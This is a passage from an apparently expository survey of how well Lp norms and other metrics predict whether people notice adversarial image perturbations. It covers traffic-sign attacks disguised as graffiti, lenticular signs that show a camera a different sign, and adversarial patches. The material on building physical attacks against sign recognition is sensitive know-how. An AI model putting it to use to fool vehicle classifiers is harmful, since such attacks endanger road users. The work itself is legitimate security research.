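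These thresholds may have been too high. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower ones might be sufficient, but they point out that lower thresholds might also stop attacks from working. Another limitation is that they asked participants what the image showed, not whether anything had changed. Someone who reads a 4 as a 9 could surely tell the two pictures apart, so the failures are convincing. But someone who answers correctly may also have noticed a change, so we can't tell from these studies how large a change must be before people notice it.

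### Where people start to notice a change

Sen and colleagues tested this by altering photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, in ten ways. Two of the alterations came from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps. The other eight were artificial, and each moved a chosen set of pixel values towards the middle of the brightness range by the same amount. The sets differed in size, position and colour.

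Participants started from the original image and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They stopped when the image looked just noticeably different, and could step back to check. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped close to that change in all four.

When a change moves s values by the same amount a, its Lp norm has a simple form:

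$$\|r\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

If the number of changed values falls by a factor of 1,000, each remaining change must become 1,000 times larger to keep the same L1 norm, about 32 times larger to keep the same L2 norm, and 10 times larger to keep the same 3-norm. To keep the same L∞ norm, the changes don't need to grow. The predicted limit on how much larger a concentrated change can be before people see it therefore depends on the norm used.

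The table shows the L1 norms, on the 0–255 scale, at which people typically noticed five of the changes to the panda. Sen and colleagues report the norms for the attack noise and the 96 scattered pixels, and the formula gives the others.

| Change to the panda photograph | Values changed | Just-noticeable change per value | L1 norm | L2 norm | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign noise | about 268,000 | 4 | 1,068,581 | 2,070 | 258 |
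| Every value moved towards mid-range | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Central box of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |

In this photograph, the attack noise became noticeable at an L1 norm about 120 times that of the 96 scattered pixels. If people had a fixed L1 threshold, the L1 column would contain roughly the same number in every row. The noise changed about 930 times as many values, so a fixed L1 threshold would also mean that people tolerated changes about 930 times larger in the scattered pixels. They tolerated changes about eight times larger, close to the 3-norm's prediction of just under ten times.

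At equal L1 norm, concentrated changes are much easier to see than evenly spread ones. An L1 limit of 1,068,581, at which the attack noise is only just visible, would also let an attacker turn a 37-by-37-pixel block from black to white. A limit of 8,928, which suits the scattered pixels, would restrict whole-image noise to an average of 0.03 steps per value.

The 32 by 32 example gives the same result. Its even change of about 3 steps is slightly below the 4 steps at which people noticed the attack noise. The concentrated change is 153 steps, about five times the threshold for the 96 scattered pixels. The images differ in size and content, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough that the concentrated version is almost certainly easier to see.

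### How well the 3-norm fits

To find the best approximation, Sen and colleagues calculated each measure for all the images that participants had marked as just noticeably different. They divided each result by the same measure of the original photograph, to make the results comparable, and looked for the measure that varied least. The 3-norm varied least, but they say that it still showed "significant variability". For the five panda changes above, the largest 3-norm is more than three times the smallest.

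*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, reports how much the typical just-noticeable values vary for each photograph. The figure is the largest value divided by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1.

| Photograph | L1 norm | L2 norm | 3-norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
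| Panda | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw | 499,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |

The very large L1 ratios come from the weakest data in the experiment. The panda's ratio is a change of 9.5 steps in all 268,203 values divided by a change of 34.5 steps in one value. Participants gave up on about half of the single-value trials without seeing any difference, and the calculation leaves out the trials they gave up on. The longer panda table gives a more useful comparison. Its largest L1 norm is 285 times its smallest, so the L1 norm is still a very poor measure of visibility.

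The case for exactly p = 3 is weaker than the case against L1. It comes from three photographs and ten kinds of change that the researchers picked, and a different selection might favour another value. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks with p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between changing few values substantially and changing neighbouring values smoothly. They treat both properties as helpful for hiding a perturbation, but they didn't try values above 2 or test human observers. Their result is about which norm works well for constructing attacks, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a 3-norm fits visibility better.

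When a norm doesn't match human thresholds, a security limit based on it can exclude perturbations people don't notice and include ones they do. Sen and colleagues illustrate this with a common L∞ limit of 8 steps. On the cat photograph, changing a block of 8 by 12 pixels by 20 steps was enough to fool the Inception v3 network, but people didn't notice the block until the change reached 35 steps. A defender who considered only perturbations within the limit would overlook this attack. On the panda, people noticed the fast gradient sign noise at 4 steps, well inside the limit.

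### Position, colour and texture

Some of the remaining scatter would persist with any value of p, because people respond differently to changes that have the same norm for every p. In the cat image, for instance, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered and 37 when they lay around the eyes. Sen and colleagues had expected this, since people presumably pay attention to eyes.

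Colour also affects visibility. Changing all three colours in 96 pixels and changing only red in 288 pixels both alter 288 values. On the panda image, people noticed the three-colour change at 31 steps and the red change at 57.5. Part of the difference may come from concentrating the three-colour change in fewer pixels, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of colour.

The pattern formed by neighbouring values also affects visibility. The fast gradient sign noise and the shift towards mid-range both change almost every value by the same amount, so at equal strength all their norms match. Yet people noticed the noise at 4 steps and the shift only at 9.5, probably because the shift slightly lowers the contrast of the whole picture, while the noise adds grain.

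People noticed a 6-step shift inside the central box, which covers about a ninth of the panda picture, but noticed a shift of the whole picture only at 9.5 steps. The whole-picture shift changes more values by a larger amount, so its Lp norm is larger for every p, and no Lp norm can explain why the shift in the box was easier to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the box stood out against the black-and-white animal.

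The original picture also affects visibility, but the L1 norm of a perturbation does not depend on it. Texture can hide a change because a pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern with similar detail, an effect known as contrast masking. Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, note that most people are more sensitive to distortion in smooth areas than in busy textures.

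Quan and colleagues add two kinds of noise to the same photograph. Both noisy versions have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 19.46 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 27 steps per value. The picture looks grainy when the noise is spread at random and much cleaner when the noise follows the texture. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the squared changes, so the two versions have equal L2 norms, but not necessarily equal L1 norms. The comparison also uses only one picture, which the reader has to judge by eye.

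There is similar evidence from photographs of faces. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) asked paid online workers to spot altered photographs. The alterations seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, which is smooth. Perturbations with the same L1 norm can therefore be hard to see in one photograph and obvious in another, and an average over a mixed set of photographs doesn't separate these cases.

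### How far the data support norms

Norms take little computation and are easy for a search algorithm to reduce. Sen and colleagues note that many researchers readily admit to using them for mathematical convenience. One could still argue that norms, though imperfect, are accurate enough for the small, spread-out noise that many attacks produce.

That argument works for a single pattern at different strengths. Doubling every change doubles every Lp norm, so all the norms rank the versions in the same order, and the stronger version is normally easier to see. It also hardly matters whether a researcher reports the L1 norm per value or the L∞ norm when the noise is evenly spread.

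In a *perception-in-the-loop* search, a person repeatedly picks the altered images closest to the original, so their choices can be compared directly with L1 norms. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar gave 20 participants ten pictures, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked them to pick the five closest to each original. On average, two participants' choices differed by about 0.75 images out of five, and a participant's choices differed from the five images with the lowest L1 norms by 1.18.

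Salamati and colleagues conclude that ranking by L1 differs from ranking by human perception, but L1 did fairly well in their test. Five images picked at random from the 20 versions would differ from a participant's five by 3.75 images on average, and the L1 ranking came much closer than that. The versions of each picture came from a single search, whose settings match those the researchers used elsewhere to shift the colours of a whole picture. The versions therefore probably differed more in strength than in pattern, and L1 should be good at ranking such versions.

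The face study supports a similar view of L2. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues tested four black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs. Eleven workers voted on whether each photograph had been altered. For the NES attack, the share of correct majority votes rose from 47%, about what guessing would give, to 82% as the average L2 norm rose from 4.5 to 9.1. But at average L2 norms just under 5, the share was 42% for the Bandits attack and 59% for SimBA. Each percentage comes from at most 100 images, so chance may explain part of that gap.

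Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues call the L2 norm suboptimal because detection doesn't rise linearly with it. That standard seems too strict, because a threshold only requires detection to increase with the norm, and it mostly did. Every setting with an average L2 norm below 6 scored 64% or less, and every setting above 11 scored at least 95%. Between those values, a higher norm was less reliably matched by a higher score, and one setting with a norm of 10 scored only 60%.

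More recent tests also show that norms are less reliable across attacks than within one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on systems that process both images and text, all with an L∞ limit of 16 steps. Ten participants each saw ten altered images from every attack and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because participants had to choose half the images, these percentages measure relative visibility, not how often people would spot an attack unprompted.

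In a separate test in the same study, lowering one attack's limit from 16 to 8 reduced the share of its altered images that participants identified from 42% to 27.4%. However, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a limit of 8 for its introductory example of a "highly perturbed" image. Evidently, an image can count as highly perturbed in one study at a limit where participants in another miss most of the altered images.

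Researchers can partly avoid the problem by setting a separate limit for each attack. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which levels of noise were imperceptible. They settled on an L1 norm of 20, an L2 norm of 2 and an L∞ norm of 16/255, each for a different attack. In any image with more than 319 values, noise that changes every value by 16/255 meets the L∞ limit but has an L1 norm above 20. A limit of 20 therefore makes sense for the L1 attack they examined, but not as a general threshold for visibility.

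Other researchers no longer use a norm to claim that perturbations are invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, describes its perturbations as bounded but does not call them imperceptible, even at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

In one comparison, L1 clearly matched visible distortion better than L∞. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) compared EAD, the attack that favours sparse changes, with projected gradient descent on MNIST digits. Both attacks' perturbations had an average L∞ norm of 0.8, but their average L1 norms were about 19 for EAD and about 270 for projected gradient descent. The EAD digits looked much less distorted, which fits Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that L1 might suit human observers better than L∞. However, Sharma and Chen judged the images themselves, and EAD succeeded only about 40%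 of the time at that setting, compared with nearly 100% for projected gradient descent.

L1 is least reliable for comparing sparse attacks with spread-out ones, though researchers often use it for that. On the 0–1 scale, people noticed the 96 scattered pixels on the panda at an L1 norm of 35 and the fast gradient sign noise at about 4,190. The averages in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, from 40.9 for EAD to 864.2 for the iterative fast gradient method, all fall between those figures, so the L1 norm alone can't show which of these perturbations a person would notice.

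The average L1 norm may even rank the iterative method's and EAD's perturbations in the wrong order. The iterative method's largest changes averaged about 2.6 steps, below the 4 steps at which people noticed similar noise on the panda. EAD's largest changes averaged about 75 steps. If the panda results apply to other photographs, the iterative method's perturbations would be harder to see than EAD's, despite having a much higher L1 norm.

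## Attacks limited by location instead of size

Sitawarin and colleagues give an average L1 norm for every attack except Custom Sign, the attack that limits only the location of its changes. They enter "N.A." for it and describe the norm in the text as "not applicable". Since the perturbations still have an L1 norm, "not applicable" must mean that the norm wouldn't measure perceptibility, which is what they report it for.

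### The Custom Sign attack

Custom Sign starts from a blank blue, orange or white disc instead of a real sign or logo. A mask marks the part of the disc that the attack may colour. Sitawarin and colleagues used six masks: a circle, a heart, a star, a cross, the words "Hello, World!" and a combination of shapes. They attacked each of the 18 pairs of disc and mask with 10 randomly chosen target labels, which gave 180 altered signs.

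The search is the same as for traffic signs, but with the size penalty effectively switched off. The attack may use any colour inside the mask. The typical result is a shape or phrase filled with various colours on a plain disc. Some attacks coloured only part of the mask, leaving the shape incomplete.

The classifier was already confident about the blank discs, but the labels it gave them were arbitrary and changed with the viewing angle and the brightness. A blank disc is therefore useless to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. In the examples that Sitawarin and colleagues show, colouring the mask made the classifier choose the target label in most of 100 random variations of each picture.

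They report that limiting the perturbation's location instead of its size lowered the attack's success rate on digital images against their main classifier. The table gives the success rates from their other tests. The "second network" is one the attack had not used.

| Test | Custom Sign | Altered logos | Altered traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to resist attacks, digital images | 6.67% | 11.42% | 2.53% |
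| Classifier trained to resist attacks, simulated road conditions | 5.77% | 7.42% | 2.47% |
| Second network, digital images | 3.33% | 14.28% | 7.14% |
| Second network, simulated road conditions | 6.00% | 12.57% | 6.08% |
| Drive-by test, main classifier | 96.51% | 52.50% | 92.82% |
| Drive-by test, second network | 97.71% | 32.73% | 96.68% |

The drive-by figures differ from the others mostly because of how the signs were selected. The first four rows cover all 180 Custom Signs, so 3.33% is six signs. For the drive-by tests, Sitawarin and colleagues printed two signs that had done consistently well in simulation. For the second network, they report results only for the better-performing sign.

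They mounted each sign on a pole, drove towards it from about 25 metres away at about 16 km/h, and ran the recognition system on every fifth frame of the video. The rate is the share of frames given the target label, among those in which the system detected a sign. *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the work, gives 95.24% for Custom Sign.

So the drive-by test shows that at least one sign of this kind works very reliably on the road, not that 96.51% of them do. The test also used only classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) note that work in this area had generally tested academic models, so the effect on commercial systems was unclear.

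### What the L1 norm would mean here

For a Custom Sign, the norm would measure the difference between the coloured disc and the blank one. The sum should exclude values in the search array r that fall outside the mask, because they never appear in the picture. There are at least four reasons to distrust the result, some stronger than others.

When an attack has a penalty on size, its norm roughly indicates how much change it needed. Custom Sign has no such penalty, so it may turn a white pixel black where light grey would have worked just as well. Its norm would therefore measure how much the search happened to change, and comparing it with the 37.71 for altered traffic signs would be unfair.

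Sitawarin and colleagues give a similar reason for leaving the cell empty. They say the norm is not applicable because the attack may add arbitrary perturbations within the mask. But this doesn't justify the omission, because the L1 norm can be measured even when an attack doesn't try to minimise it. They themselves report average L1 norms for versions of their attack that penalised L2 or L∞ rather than L1.

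The mask's area limits how large the L1 norm can be. If a mask covers 256 pixels, a quarter of a 32 by 32 image, the norm can reach 768 (3 for each pixel), about 20 times the average for altered traffic signs. The exact limit also depends on the disc's colours, since a white pixel can change by 3 in total, by turning black, while a mid-grey pixel can change by only 1.5.

An average over all 180 signs would therefore depend heavily on which shapes the researchers drew. Replacing the star with a larger one would raise the average even if the attack worked the same way, so the number is hard to interpret without the area of the shapes. But an L∞ limit also caps the L1 norm, and nobody calls the norm inapplicable to attacks with that limit.

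The L1 norm compares the coloured sign with a blank disc that existed only on a computer, so no passer-by has seen the original. Suppose a white disc carries a black star of 100 pixels, with some faint coloured noise inside it. The L1 norm is about 300 if the original is a blank disc. If the original already has a plain black star, only the noise counts, and the norm might be 10. The norm can therefore vary by a factor of 30 even though drivers see the same sign.

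Sitawarin and colleagues intend the change to be visible, but they want the sign to pass for something ordinary, so they suggest masks in the form of graffiti or text that suits the surroundings. A larger norm may well go with a better disguise in this attack, because lettering has to stand out from its background to look like lettering. A fully coloured "Hello, World!" has a higher norm than a half-filled one, but it probably looks more deliberate and less odd. The researchers chose to display signs with well-filled masks because the text or shape was clearer.

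The good reasons for writing "N.A." in a column about perceptibility are that the viewer doesn't see the original image and that the attack is meant to be visible. Extra information about the mask would not fix either problem, because they concern what the norm compares and what the attack is for. The missing size limit and the ceiling only mean that the norm needs context, so it is a little odd that the paper's explanation rests on the missing size limit.

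The missing size limit and the ceiling apply to every region-constrained attack by definition, but the other two problems apply only to some. A sticker on a stop sign alters something every driver knows well, and a patch of garish noise isn't designed to look ordinary. Custom Sign is the only attack in the traffic-sign study that has all four problems. An altered logo comes close because a driver doesn't see the original beside it, but most drivers remember the logo well enough to notice a large change.

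None of this shows that the disguise works. Sitawarin and colleagues call the result inconspicuous, but they didn't ask people whether they would take a multicoloured greeting on a round roadside sign for graffiti or think it should be reported.

### Patches and local noise

An adversarial patch replaces part of the picture instead of adding to it. Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, write the altered image as

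$$x' = m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$$

Here p is the patch, m is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies the arrays value by value. The viewer sees the patch where the mask is 1 and the original photograph x where it is 0.

The L1 norm of this change depends on what the patch covers. A white patch of 100 pixels has a norm of 300 on a black background and 0 on a white one. The norm of 0 is right, since a white patch on a white background is invisible. But a patch is usually a busy printed pattern that stands out against almost any background, and its norm depends on the brightness of both the patch and the part of the scene it hides. Moving such a patch from a dark table to a pale one changes its norm without making it any less obvious.

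Bai and colleagues say that patches break the norm limits on ordinary perturbations and are noticeable because they look exotic, so they design their own to blend in. They trace the idea of patches back to an attack that changes a single pixel to any value. That attack is about as limited by location as an attack can be, yet its L1 norm can't exceed 3 in an image of any size, which is less than a tenth of the average for altered traffic signs. So an attack can change a pixel by any amount and still have a small norm.

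*LaVAN*, which puts visible noise in a small box, is a less extreme case. In a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, a box covering 2% of the image contains about 1,788 pixels. If the noise changed each color value by 0.5 on average, its L1 norm would be about 2,680. Volunteers in Sen and colleagues' experiment first noticed fast gradient sign noise on a photograph of the same size at an L1 norm of about 4,190, so an easily visible patch would have a lower L1 norm than noise that people can barely see.

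The average L1 norm is applicable to *LaVAN* because the original photograph exists, a person can compare the two versions, and the noise isn't disguised as something else. But the norm is a very poor measure of how visible the noise is, for the same reason that it fails for any concentrated change.

### Stickers and signs with two pictures

Like Custom Sign, stickers on stop signs make a visible change that looks harmless. According to SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report*, a team from four American universities fooled a classifier every time with small stickers styled as street art, and two-thirds of the time with stickers styled as simple graffiti. The team said its perturbations imitated vandalism or art so that a casual observer would be less likely to detect the attack.

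The L1 norm is a poor guide to whether a driver would become suspicious of an altered stop sign, even though there is a familiar clean sign to compare it with. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a sticker that changes 40 pixels by 0.6 in each colour channel has a norm of 72, while a shadow that lowers every value in the image by 0.1 has a norm of about 307. The driver will ignore the shadow but might wonder about the sticker.

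The success rates don't show whether the street-art disguise fooled pedestrians either. They measure only the classifier's mistakes, so a rate of 100% is possible even if the disguise fooled no pedestrians.

Signs made by lenticular printing go further. These show different pictures at different viewing angles, like the ridged postcards on which an image seems to move. Sitawarin and colleagues propose using them to show a driver one traffic sign while a camera mounted lower down sees another. They put three such signs on an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres away:

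| Camera height | First sign | Second sign | Third sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Speed limit 60 | Turn left | Turn right |
| 0.8 m | No passing | Speed limit 60 | Turn left |
| 0.5 m | No passing | Speed limit 60 | Turn left |

The classifier correctly identified the visible sign every time, with a confidence of 1.0. The danger is that the driver and the car see different signs from their different angles and act on them. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a person and a camera at the same angle would agree on the sign, and they do not classify the method as one that uses adversarial examples.

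An L1 norm compares an original image with an altered one, and a lenticular sign has no obvious pair to compare. The difference between the driver's picture and the camera's would be large, but no single viewer sees both at once. The driver sees an ordinary sign, so from the driver's seat the perturbation is zero. Either number is defensible, but neither measures how likely someone is to notice the trick. That depends on whether the picture flips as a person walks or drives past, which still photographs from three heights can't show. This is the only case here where "not applicable" is true without qualification.

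### Confining a change can lower its norms

A norm listed as "N.A." isn't necessarily enormous if the attack confines its changes to a region. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) took an ordinary iterative attack and multiplied each step by a mask, so that only the chosen pixels could change. They set no limit on any norm. The attack changed values by about 1/255 per step for 250 steps, so it could in principle move a pixel across almost the whole brightness range.

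The researchers worked with ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and three networks: AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For every ordered pair of networks, they generated 2,000 adversarial examples on the first network that also fooled the second. They then repeated the attacks on the same photographs, confining the changes to each of nine regions: a central square, an outer frame and a random scatter of pixels, each in three sizes. About 76% of the confined attacks still fooled the second network.

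The table gives the average norms for two of the six pairs and the smallest version of each region, on the 0–1 scale.

| Region | Share of pixels | AlexNet to VGG-16: L2 | AlexNet to VGG-16: L∞ | ResNet-50 to AlexNet: L2 | ResNet-50 to AlexNet: L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 7.35 | 0.07 | 6.79 | 0.07 |
| Central square, 90 by 90 pixels | 16% | 6.55 | 0.15 | 3.54 | 0.09 |
| Random pixels | 17% | 8.11 | 0.15 | 4.59 | 0.10 |
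| Outer frame | 17% | 9.86 | 0.18 | 4.77 | 0.13 |

Confining the attack to the small central square lowered the average L2 norm and raised the average L∞ norm for all six pairs. This makes sense if the middle of a photograph usually contains the object that the classifier responds to. The attack makes fewer unhelpful changes to the background, but it has to change the remaining pixels more. The frame contains little of the object, and confining the attack to it raised the L2 norm for four of the six pairs. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for a well-chosen region, but not for every region.

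These averages may be biased because the confined rows include only attacks that still worked, and those may have been on easier photographs. Ozbulak and colleagues also compared each confined perturbation with the unconfined one for the same photograph, which removes this problem. For the smallest regions, between 77% and 85% of the confined perturbations had a lower L2 norm, depending on the pair of networks. Over all the regions, 43% had a lower L∞ norm.

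The reported L2 norms set upper limits on the L1 norms, which aren't reported. The L1 norm can be no larger than the L2 norm times the square root of the number of changed values. From AlexNet to VGG-16, the average L1 norm is therefore at most about 2,850 for the whole image, 1,020 for the central square and 1,580 for the frame. These limits don't prove that the L1 norm was lower for the square or the frame than for the whole image. But a decrease seems likely for the square and is possible even for the frame, where the L2 norm rose.

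Ozbulak and colleagues were worried about defences that guarantee protection against any perturbation below a certain norm. If confining an attack brings it under that norm, the limit needs to be reconsidered. Their results are much less informative about visibility. The average largest change roughly doubled when AlexNet attacks were confined to the central square, so the confined perturbations might be easier to see despite their smaller L2 norms.

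### Reporting the area and the strength separately

For a region-constrained attack, the L1 norm is the number of values in the mask multiplied by their average change. Reporting both factors would let a reader calculate the norm and see how each contributes to it.

The average change inside the mask removes the effect of the mask's size, so it is useful for comparing the star with the words "Hello, World!". It can't measure visibility on its own, because a dot and a blot the size of the sign can have the same average. The average also drops if the attack leaves part of the mask blank, as some Custom Sign attacks did, even though the coloured part is as bright as before.

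The mask's area is the more informative of the two, and *LaVAN* already describes its noise this way. An area given as a percentage should state whether it is a percentage of the image or of the sign. A round sign that just fits into a 32 by 32 image has about 804 pixels, so a 256-pixel mask covers 25% of the image but 32% of the sign. On the 30-inch prints from the road test, the mask would cover about 225 square inches, which is easy to picture.

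The altered area of the sign and the average change within it would have been a reasonable entry in place of "N.A.". These two figures still leave out the colours, pattern and position of the change, and they can't show whether a driver would take the result for graffiti.

### Dividing by the number of changed values

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, tried to combine strength and extent in a single score. They had noticed that a patch looks more obvious than spread-out noise with the same L2 norm. Their normalised disturbance visibility (NDV) index divides the L2 norm by the number of changed values and multiplies the result by 1,000:

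$$\text{NDV}=1000\cdot\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|r\|_0}$$

The denominator includes a tiny constant for technical reasons. A higher score is supposed to mean a more visible change. When two perturbations have the same L2 norm, the one with fewer changed values gets the higher score, so the index works as intended in the case it was designed for.

If an attack changes s values by the same amount a, the L2 norm is a√s and the index is 1000a/√s, so a larger patch of the same strength wrongly scores lower. The table shows this for a 32 by 32 colour image in which every colour value inside the patch changes by 0.5.

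| Change | L1 norm | Average change per changed value | Share of pixels changed | NDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 21 pixels | 31.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 63.0 |
| Patch of 256 pixels | 384 | 0.5 | 25% | 18.0 |
| Whole image | 1,536 | 0.5 | 100% | 9.0 |
| Patch of 21 pixels, and a change of 1/255 everywhere else | 43.3 | 0.014 | 100% | 1.3 |

By this index, repainting the whole picture is only a seventh as visible as repainting 21 pixels. The L1 norm at least ranks the two correctly. The last row is a worse case, because the NDV falls from 63.0 in the first row to 1.3, although the added change is one step on the 0–255 scale and a person could hardly tell the two images apart. The average per changed value also falls sharply. Any score that divides by the number of changed values has this weakness, because a change too small to see adds as much to the denominator as a change from black to white.

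The published figures suggest a further problem, which is that the index depends on image size. When an attack changes nearly every value, the index is the L2 norm divided by a constant set by the image size. Zhang and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121 networks with their own method and report an NDV of 0.744 on CIFAR-10 and 0.084 on ImageNet. The root-mean-square change per value was about 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet, so the ninefold difference in the index mostly reflects image size.

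In their comparison of existing attacks, two measures also rank the visibility of the Boundary and Square attacks in opposite order. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, the perturbations had almost equal L2 norms, 13.98 for Boundary and 13.66 for Square. The NDV was 0.092 for Boundary and 0.153 for Square, so Square is more visible by this measure. The structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.78 for Boundary and 0.94 for Square, so Boundary is more visible by that index.

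At most one of these rankings can match what people see. Zhang and colleagues support theirs with three sets of example pictures, in which they find the Square attack's colour changes and artefacts more noticeable. The pictures compare Square with their own attack, not with Boundary, and they report no test with observers. The index may be a fair way to rank a patchy perturbation against a smooth one when both have the same L2 norm and image size. It ranks patches of different sizes in the wrong order, and Custom Sign's six masks would need that kind of comparison.

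### Measuring the mask instead of the change

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, apply the L1 norm to the mask itself. They study perturbations that work on many images, mainly against CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. One version of their attack is a patch. It uses the same formula as Bai and colleagues to combine the patch with the picture, except that the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 gives a pixel that is 30% patch and 70% original photograph. The search adjusts both the mask and the pattern, with a penalty for a large $\|m\|_1$.

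Since no mask value is negative, $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values, which equals the patch's area multiplied by its average opacity. An opaque patch of 100 pixels and a patch of 400 pixels at 25% opacity both have a norm of 100. If the mask contains only zeros and ones, as in Custom Sign, the norm is the number of pixels the mask covers.

This measure has an advantage over the usual L1 norm because it doesn't involve the original picture. Its value is the same whether the patch lies on a dark table or a pale one, and it could be calculated for a sign whose blank version nobody has seen. Faint changes elsewhere also can't lower it, since extra coverage only adds to the sum.

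The penalty $\|m\|_1$ ignores colour, so a pink patch and a grey patch of the same size score the same on a grey wall, although only the pink one stands out. Huang and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the patch "small and hard to notice". It does favour a small or faint patch, but whether that patch is hard to notice depends on its pattern and surroundings, which $\|m\|_1$ does not measure. They add a second penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring values, which makes the mask and the pattern smoother, but a smooth patch can still stand out because of its colour.

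## Formulas that estimate visibility

A full-reference measure scores an altered image by comparing it with its original. The L1 norm is a very simple one. Other measures are designed to reflect more of human vision, such as its sensitivity to local contrast, colour or texture, and researchers report them alongside norms or instead of them. For example, in *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) avoided norms because their attack combines several norms in a single image, so any one norm would not have measured the perturbation well.

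### Peak signal-to-noise ratio

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) takes the mean squared change per value and puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\|r\|_2^2/n}$$

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, 1 or 255 depending on the scale, and n is the number of values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Each drop of 10 decibels means the mean squared change has grown tenfold.

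The two 32 by 32 images with equal L1 norms have very different PSNRs. The PSNR is about 38 decibels for the image with a change of 0.0123 in every value and about 21 decibels for the one with 21 strongly altered pixels. The mean squared change is about 49 times larger in the second image, so PSNR correctly ranks the concentrated change as more visible.

It does so only because it squares the changes, as the L2 norm does. Tran and colleagues describe PSNR as basically an L2 measure, and their results support this. On CIFAR-10, both of their attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5 scored 40.89 decibels. The formula gives this value for any perturbation that reaches the limit, whatever it looks like.

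PSNR also has no fixed threshold of visibility. The just-noticeable change to the panda photograph has a PSNR of about 36 decibels for the fast gradient sign noise and 48 for the 96 scattered pixels. If a researcher treated everything above 40 decibels as invisible, the scattered pixels could change by about two and a half times the just-noticeable amount and still count as invisible.

### Structural similarity

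The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For one window in the original x and the same window in the altered image x̂, the score is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x}+C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat x}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat x}^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance, and $\sigma_{x\hat x}$ is the covariance, which is high when the light and dark parts of the two windows line up. The small constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0–1 scale, keep the result stable in dark or flat windows. A score of 1 means the windows are identical, and a score near 0 means their patterns have almost nothing in common. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

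Unlike a norm of the perturbation, SSIM also depends on the original image. Suppose a fine grain brightens half the pixels in a window by 0.0123 and darkens the other half by the same amount. In a perfectly flat window, the score drops to about 0.86. In a busy window whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, it drops only to about 0.998. The L1 norm is the same in both cases, but people would see the grain more easily on the flat background.

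Many implementations convert the images to greyscale first, so replacing a red area with a green one of equal brightness doesn't affect the score, even though the change is easy to see.

### Colour distance

CIEDE2000 is a formula from colour science for the difference between two colours. It first converts the pixel values into lightness L′, chroma C′ (how vivid the colour is) and hue H′, and then calculates

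$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_LS_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_CS_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_HS_H}}$$

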